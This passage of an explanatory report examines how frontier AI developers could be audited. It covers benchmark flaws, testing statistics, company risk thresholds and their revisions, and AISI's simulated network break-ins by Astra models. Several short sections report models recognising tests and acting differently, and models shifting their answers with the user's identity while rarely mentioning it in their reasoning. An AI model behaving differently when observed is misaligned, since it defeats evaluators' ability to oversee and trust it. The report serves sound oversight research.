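Shlegeris adds that, for any of the five candidates, an auditor can assess either whether a company is handling today's risks or whether it is on course to handle those of more powerful models. Risks may stay minor until shortly before they become severe, so an audit of today's risks could give very little warning. But an auditor who judges preparedness has to make many assumptions about future AI, which the company can easily dispute.

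### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Most of these proposals focus on pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object that imagined catastrophes have drawn attention away from what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They argue that risk depends on which harms someone chooses to name and measure, not only on the model. When experts treat risk as a technical problem, they tend to look for technical fixes and pay less attention to who is accountable and how victims can get redress.

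The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

Evaluators can measure some of these harms. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, checking for behaviour that helps or harms users. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1 per cent. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3 per cent of the time. Another AI model scored the conversations, and a majority of human experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Because the users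 were simulated, the study measures how models behave, not how months of conversation with them affect people. Even so, a developer whose models pass every test for catastrophic risk could do badly on this benchmark.

The main argument against adding such harms to a frontier audit is that wider audits tend to be shallower. An auditor with 1,000 hours can spend 250 on each of four subjects but only 100 on each of ten. Each new subject may also require new specialists. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Brundage and colleagues argue that holding every audit to the same standard would either "hollow out" audits where they most need to be strong or burden companies where a lighter check would do. They use this argument to justify different levels of assurance, but it also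 applies to scope.

This is a good reason to hold separate audits, but it doesn't justify ignoring everyday harms. Whether hiring software favours men depends partly on how an employer uses it, and an auditor can often investigate that without seeing the developer's secrets. Mökander and colleagues expected model and application audits to deal with discrimination better than governance audits. Brundage and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover companies that only build products on someone else's model, so it would exclude the seller of such hiring software.

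A separate audit can also be too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that the law's scope appears too limited to have changed employers' behaviour much.

### What the camps agree on

Few people in this debate think the public should rely on a developer's word alone. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts some outside checks, and Shlegeris expects companies to supply most of the facts but wants outsiders to judge what those facts show. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as one that lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims about the risks and about whether the practices work.

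Many specialists also agree that testing the public product isn't enough. METR now proposes to examine whether a developer's internal AI agents could get away with serious harm, whether training may hide signs of worse behaviour, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. An auditor could not answer these questions by testing a released model, because they concern what happens inside the company.

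There is less agreement on how to divide the work, but most proposals allow more than one kind of audit. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy without dismissing either. Mökander and colleagues argued that their three layers would give effective assurance only if auditors coordinated them. Brundage and colleagues still treat models and systems as central to a frontier company's work.

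## Which tools can auditors use, and do they measure what they claim?

An auditor of a frontier developer can test its models, attack them, watch people use them, examine their internal workings, read the company's records and question its staff. These methods suit different questions, and most are better for refuting a reassuring claim than for confirming it.

### What each tool can establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as the questions about laboratory technique in the pathogen example, with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run, and their scores can be compared between models tested under the same conditions. But a score measures performance only on those questions, so the auditor needs a separate argument that a high-scoring model could also guide a novice through the work.

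Red teaming, like penetration testing, can disprove a claim that safeguards always hold, but a failed attack proves little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) concedes that even expert teams may miss new kinds of attack, and that the most dangerous ones may be discovered only after release. It adds that safety training often changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible.

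A novice study measures how much better untrained people do with the model than without it, which is closer to the actual harm. In the laboratory trial described earlier, 30 of 50 volunteers succeeded with the model and 10 of 50 without it, a difference of 40 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.089, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 58 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

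But if only 12 of the 50 had succeeded with the model, the difference would be 4 percentage points, with an interval from about −12 to +20. The developer could truthfully report no significant effect, even though the data would be compatible with the model doubling novices' success rate. Such studies also have to use harmless stand-in tasks, and volunteers may give up sooner than a terrorist would.

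Long agent tasks show whether a model can work without a person guiding each step, as it might in a cyberattack. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, so the horizon is not the length of task that people can safely hand over to it.

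To inspect a model's internals, researchers record the numbers inside it as it processes a prompt and look for patterns that accompany a concept, such as deception. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the answers change, which is better evidence than a correlation. This takes access that ordinary users don't have. If researchers find no worrying pattern, there may still be one they missed, because nobody fully understands what the patterns in a large model mean.

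Document reviewers can ask whether a test suits its purpose and whether the company's conclusion follows from the results. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that these reviewers find, such as circular arguments and selective use of favourable data. But documents describe how a company meant its safeguards to work, and a reviewer who runs no tests will not find a bug in the testing software. Assessors who repeat a test often find such errors. Because repeating every test is expensive, they usually choose those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit.

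Interviews help auditors interpret other evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessors spoke to staff and saw internal data on training, benchmark scores of unreleased models and a forecast for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even so, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

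### Tests that stop measuring

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. The Frontier Model Forum notes, for example, that questions about pathogens may test general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and that hacking exercises may reward skill at puzzles. A careful reviewer could spot these problems from the test's design, but others emerge only when someone audits the test item by item, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard measure of how well AI models write software.

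SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems based on real faults in open-source programs. The model reads a description of the fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the description didn't mention, so they rejected repairs that worked. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

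That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. Even if the other 418 were all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so there was little room to measure further improvement.

Answers had also leaked into training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the problems. OpenAI warns that any benchmark built from public material runs this risk. Because leaked answers raise a score while unfair tests lower it, an auditor can't correct the score by adding or subtracting a few points.

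In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests were too weak to detect an incomplete repair.

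OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But its evidence of leaked answers counts against its own model as well as its competitors'. Its two audits also raise concerns about less popular tests, whose faults could more easily go unnoticed. Thousands of engineers had reason to look for faults in SWE-bench, while a private test of biological knowledge may have had only a handful of readers.

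### One try or every try

Most benchmark scores are averages over single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. Its test has 136 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each task comes in four slightly different versions, and each model tried every version six times. The researchers used these attempts to calculate how often a model would succeed under stricter and looser requirements.

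| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries, four on each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on one try but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to get all 16 answers right. If its errors were random, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time (0.978^16). It did better because its errors cluster on a few prompts that it gets wrong almost every time. An auditor would therefore learn little by repeating the same prompt to this model, and more by changing the prompt. When one of the 12 best models made errors on a task, they were usually in only one of the task's four versions, and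 the model answered the other three correctly on every try, so an auditor who used only those three would have missed the errors.

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found an even stronger effect of wording when it asked 17 text models in various scenarios whether they were human or AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 per cent.

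*Humanity's First Exam* includes only tasks that at least one model had failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. Its failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will fail a customer in everyday use, but the gap between the columns matters for any audit. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a safeguard has to work every time, and the auditor of a filter needs a figure like those on the right of the table. If a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question in 5 per cent of attempts, someone who asks 50 times has a 1 − 0.95^50 = 92 per cent chance of getting one, even though the 5 per cent average would make the model look fairly safe.

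### What a weak attempt misses

A model's score also depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out its abilities. Developers let users choose how much written reasoning a model does before it answers, and Kelly and colleagues varied this setting. With no reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right on 8.0 per cent of tasks. At the high setting, it did so on 44.7 per cent of the same tasks.

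An auditor also cannot apply a standard correction, because the effect of more reasoning varies by task and model. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but changed its score on visual tasks by only about 3 points. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score was practically the same at low and high effort.

Besides using reasoning, a tester can give the model software tools, let it run for longer, write better instructions, or combine it with other programs. If the model succeeds under any of these conditions, it has the ability, but a failure shows only that this tester didn't bring it out with this budget. An attacker with more time may do better. A small team that tests for two days might therefore do everything correctly and still report a score far below what the model can achieve, which can give false comfort about a dangerous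 ability.

The company may prefer a low score, and few people can challenge it. The Frontier Model Forum says that experts who can both draw out a model's abilities and judge them in a field such as biology remain scarce.

### Models that recognise the user

In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published evidence that a model's answers can also depend on who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, from ordinary Americans to celebrities and well-known AI researchers.

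The average effects were small. With prominent AI figures, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just promised was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its confidence that it could solve hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused outright about as often. Some individuals produced larger shifts, up to 5 points of confidence for one safety researcher. A narrower comparison found shifts in the same direction in most of 24 models from several companies.

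Zhong and colleagues chose these tasks after a pilot suggested an effect. Several other pilot tasks, which mostly had more objective answers, showed none. The study measured models' responses to fixed prompts and provides little evidence about their performance in critical work. An effect of this size would rarely change an auditor's conclusion. But the models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 per cent of the written reasoning records from the main experiment, so an auditor who read them would probably not notice the shift.

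Models can sometimes recognise a test and respond differently, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails, and those are becoming scarce. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, discussed an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra explains that the test had nearly run out of tasks that the model would fail. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of them researchers had guessed how long a person would need.

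With so few informative tasks, the estimate also depends more on how researchers analyse the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a single statistical mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction had less effect on older models, which failed plenty of tasks.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Building a test with very long tasks is slow, since somebody has to invent problems that occupy an expert for days and then find experts to attempt them.

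Work that requires judgement raises a different problem, because no computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to measure how well AI does such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that AI still lags in judgement, but they rest on the opinions of human markers, so a company could dispute them more easily than a failed software test.

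### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor tests a model with n prompts and finds no failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n.

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is under 1 per cent. To claim a rate under one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million tests without a failure. Even that rate might not be strict enough, since a model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail 100 times a day.

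The bound weakens quickly under imperfect conditions. A single failure raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need about 475 tests to support "under 1 per cent". Reading 3 million answers at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours, so another AI model has to mark most of them. If that model misses half the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The tests also have to be independent, and 300 prompts made by rewording each of ten questions 30 times are not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the leading models' results on the four versions of a task were weakly correlated (0.09 to 0.20). By a standard correction for clustered samples, n / (1 + 3 × correlation), its 544 prompts carry about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. Several models solved at least one version of each of the 136 tasks, but Kelly and colleagues are suitably cautious about this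 perfect score and give it a 95 per cent interval that reaches down to 97.3 per cent.

A more basic assumption is that the auditor draws the tests at random from the inputs the model will receive in use. An accountant can come close to this by sampling from a closed ledger, but no one has a complete list of what people will type into a model.

A failure rate estimated from random prompts can be accurate for such prompts, but it does not measure the risk from attackers, who choose inputs because they are unusual. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's filters. An auditor who tried three million random prompts would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one, and would almost certainly report no failures. But someone who finds such a prompt through skill can use it every time and post it online, where it will work for everyone who copies it.

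Ordinary users can unintentionally invalidate the bound by holding longer conversations than the testers did, writing in other languages, or connecting the model to their email. An auditor could reduce this problem by sampling real conversations from the previous month, which would support a respectable statistical claim about that month. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of real interactions don't help anticipate new problems. The bound also applies only to the model version the auditor tested, so n resets to zero after an update.

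### Would another team reach the same result?

AI assessors mostly lack the kind of shared standards that financial auditors can consult when they disagree about an account. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that assessors often design studies and analyse results differently. It attributes some of this inconsistency to the lack of technical standards for testing dangerous abilities, and says that results are hard to compare. If one team gives a model a single attempt with little reasoning and another gives the same model ten attempts with much more, they may publish very different scores even if they agree on all the facts.

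Even one organisation can get different results for the same model. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its task set by 34 per cent and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro provides some evidence on how well separate reviewers agree about individual items. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while a panel of software engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups' judgements about the kind of fault overlapped in 74 per cent of cases, and the engineers were more than twice as likely to blame tests that were too weak. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

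Kelly and colleagues asked two AI models to name the main cause of each of 1,492 failures. The two chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning that two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 meaning that they always agree. The score is high, but both judges were among the models that took the exam, and people only spot-checked the labels. Two models with similar training might agree because they make the same mistakes.

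These comparisons concern single answers and single test items. An audit team also decides which risks to examine, how hard to test the model and how much weight to give each finding. Two teams could grade every answer the same way and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

Common reporting rules would at least let readers see where the teams differed. The Frontier Model Forum calls for standard ways to conduct, document and report assessments, and NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks also covers reporting. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody publish a model ranking without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of test audits, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists.

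Such details can change a result noticeably. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 16 answers right on 63.0 per cent of the tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, but the figure would be 67.4 per cent if its refusals to answer harmless questions did not count as errors. Kelly and colleagues report both figures, and the reasoning setting for every model, so readers can apply either rule.

They also published only 112 of their 544 prompts, to keep the answers out of training data. This protects the test from one of the faults that ruined SWE-bench Verified, but it makes the other, unfair marking, harder for outsiders to find because they can't inspect the unpublished prompts. For a test about making pathogens, publishing even a fifth of the questions might be too dangerous.

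## What result would count as failing?

Even when auditors agree on every test score, they still need a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable results. For frontier models, the company being audited mostly sets that threshold itself, in its safety framework.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A model does not fail just by crossing one. OpenAI, for example, sells models that it has placed at its highest level for cyberattack capability, which its rules allow if the safeguards are strong enough. An auditor therefore needs one standard for what the model can do and another for how well the company contains it. The frameworks are usually vaguer about containment.

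### Four companies, two risks

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. OpenAI treats a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, so OpenAI could rate a model Critical for breaking into every network it encountered, while that ability would cross no threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic handles some other risks through separate documents, such as its usage policy, but an auditor checking compliance with the *Responsible Scaling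 Policy* would have no threshold for cyberattacks to apply.

The table also includes Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 and Meta's first framework, from February 2025.

| Framework | Cyberattack | AI-accelerated research | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws. Critical: as described above | High: helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: fully automates research, or speeds up a generation of progress fivefold compared with 2024 | At High, no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, safeguards during development too |
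| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, or automates the work of any Google team that improves AI | Tighter security for the model's weights, and a safety case before wide release |
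| Meta, February 2025 | Makes possible a catastrophic scenario, such as an automated break-in at a company with best-practice defences | None | No release if the model helps significantly; a halt to development if it uniquely enables the scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk |

None of the four names a test and a score that would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic once specified its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024. It now requires a general argument that a model is far enough below a threshold, because fixed tests may miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. That reason is sensible, since benchmarks quickly stop being useful, but the change means nobody outside the company can know beforehand which result would stop a release. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out its research threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective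 than we would like".

The same people usually judge both lines. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The framework says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an auditor could defend almost any reading of "sufficiently".

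Even the more detailed thresholds leave much undefined. In a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch points out that the High level for biological weapons could mean a model that enables 0.01 per cent of novices or one that enables all of them. It also calls the High level for cyberattack vague, and objects that AI might greatly help human hackers before it automates their work.

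### Lines that moved

Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained something close to a pass mark. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards.

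In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a more flexible response. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the competitors who do are containing the risk better.

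The argument about competition may be correct, but it makes a breach harder for an auditor to establish. Under the old policy, a release without the required safeguards was a breach. An auditor applying the new policy would first have to determine how far ahead Anthropic is and how safe its competitors are, and other companies hold most of that evidence.

Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026. Two revised the research threshold, and one revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some changes tightened oversight, such as one that gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. The July version narrowed the research threshold, which no longer counts as crossed if AI is dramatically speeding up Anthropic's work but overall progress is steady or slowing because other sources of progress are diminishing.

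OpenAI has also changed what counts as failing. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers and left it to other policies. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. By then its model Astra was approaching the Critical level for cyberattack.

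Revising a threshold can be legitimate, since a company should be able to correct a bad definition when it learns more. Accounting standards also change, but a company preparing its accounts can't rewrite them when its figures look bad.

### Twelve break-ins at one company

OpenAI at first announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September 2026, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Three months later, Britain's AISI published its own evidence.

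The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger defences than an earlier simulation and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them work without human help. The figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

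| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 runs, so a second auditor would have to accept that it can do so reliably. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 is about 0.05). But the runs all attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about networks in general.

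The auditor would then have to compare the result with OpenAI's definition. The first description in that definition refers to many real-world critical systems, but AISI tested one simulated company. The second description fits better. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations, and it could well count as a novel strategy. Whether Zero Energy was a "hardened" target is more debatable. It followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

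Evidence from another evaluator could support either side. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which bear more directly on the first description. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. One auditor might conclude that a model at the Critical level should solve some Elite challenges, while another might answer that OpenAI's definition doesn't require success against the hardest targets.

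The second auditor could therefore disagree, although agreeing seems more reasonable. A model that breaks into a well-built network every time, for the price of a cheap flight, is at least close to what OpenAI meant by Critical. OpenAI has also interpreted its definition broadly. Its plain-language version in September referred to "many well-protected systems" without requiring that they be critical ones. Because OpenAI chose the stricter rating for its own model, nobody had much reason to contest the wording. If OpenAI had rated Astra only High, AISI could not have proved that rating wrong with the same figures.

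The rating also covers only the first of the two lines. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so its results don't show whether the public version is safe enough to sell.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's research threshold looks more precise because it contains a number. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so their effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of about 9 × 9 = 81.

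The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic may either "observe or expect" the doubling.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one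 is about where the company's research is heading.

Even with past data, an auditor would have struggled to determine whether the acceleration had reached a factor of 2. In August Anthropic reported that it was below 2, and METR calculated from the confidential version that it was 1.97. That figure would rise to 2 if the normal pace of research were only 1.5 per cent slower than Anthropic assumed. The normal pace is an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can measure to within 1.5 per cent. Two competent auditors could therefore have reached different conclusions.

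A forecast is even harder to judge. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner notes that outside readers cannot see enough of the forecasts to assess them. Suppose two auditors could see everything, and Anthropic's researchers put the chance of a doubling within a year at 60 per cent. One auditor might conclude that the company expects a doubling. The other might require 90 per cent, or object that a year is too far ahead. Both would have applied the policy correctly, because it sets no minimum probability or time limit.

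Financial auditors examine forecasts. A bank's allowance for loans that may go bad is one, and auditors test its assumptions and compare earlier allowances with what borrowers later failed to repay. An auditor could treat Anthropic's predictions the same way if the company recorded them in advance. This would show whether the company is regularly too optimistic or too cautious, though not whether its latest prediction is right.

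There is also a good case for letting expectations count. Benchmark scores can show that research has sped up only after the research has happened, so safeguards that depend on such proof may come too late. Declaring the threshold met too early mostly burdens the company with extra precautions, whereas declaring it too late exposes everyone else. A rule that favours early declarations therefore makes sense, even if auditors cannot verify them.

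It is less clear which precautions the declaration triggers. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the research threshold. If the company's overall pace has met the threshold but no current model has, an auditor could argue either that the review is required now or that it is required only when the expected models arrive.

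### Europe's rule: define your own tiers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly lets the developers who sign it decide what result would count as failing. They must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they define their own "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer may define another kind of criterion.

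The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

These rules give an auditor more to check than a purely voluntary framework does, including whether the tiers exist, whether they can be measured and whether the company kept its safety margin. But two developers can set different tiers for the same risk and both comply. Because the rules require an unreached tier, a developer whose model passes its highest tier has to add another above it. In practice, a company may rely largely on its existing framework to comply. For example, OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation when it explained how it meets the code and California's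 law.

Leaving the choice to developers is defensible because they know more than regulators about what new models can do, and a fixed legal line could be obsolete within months. The code requires companies to write down their criteria, so regulators can later compare them and adopt the best.

### Borrowing limits from reactors and aircraft

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core in every 10,000 years of operation. In aviation, the expected rate of a failure that would destroy an airliner must be below one per billion flight hours. Some researchers want similar limits for AI, set by someone other than the developer.

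In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss thresholds that would state directly how much risk is too much, such as how far a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and, for now, base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. California's definition of catastrophic risk specifies amounts of harm but not an acceptable probability of that harm.

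The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Suppose a regulator allowed a developer a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling a deadly biological attack. The developer estimates that ten groups a year will seriously try, that 10 per cent of them will get past its filters, and that the model's help will turn failure into success for 1 per cent of those. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times over the limit. But if each of the three estimates is ten times too high, the true figure is 1 in 100,000, which is well within the limit. The regulator cannot tell from the calculation whether the estimates are that far off.

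Engineers have decades of records on how often valves and pumps fail, but AI developers have little comparable data on catastrophes and also face attackers who adapt. Even the American nuclear safety goals, which contain the best-known numerical targets, don't cover sabotage.

Defenders of numerical limits reply that even a rough estimate makes judgement more disciplined. The developer in the example has to publish three assumptions, and an auditor can test at least one of them. If a red team finds that half of skilled attackers get past the filters, the estimate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. To meet the limit with better filters alone, the developer would have to stop all but 1 in 1,000 groups. A company that said it met the limit this way would be making a specific claim about its filters, which outsiders could challenge.

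Nuclear power offers some support for this reply. The first big American study of reactor risk, in 1975, drew heavy criticism for understating its uncertainty, and the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in 1979. Engineers kept the method and improved the data, and the regulator adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. But a precise-looking number may still be a guess, so an AI regulator would need to require the range of plausible estimates as well as the best one.

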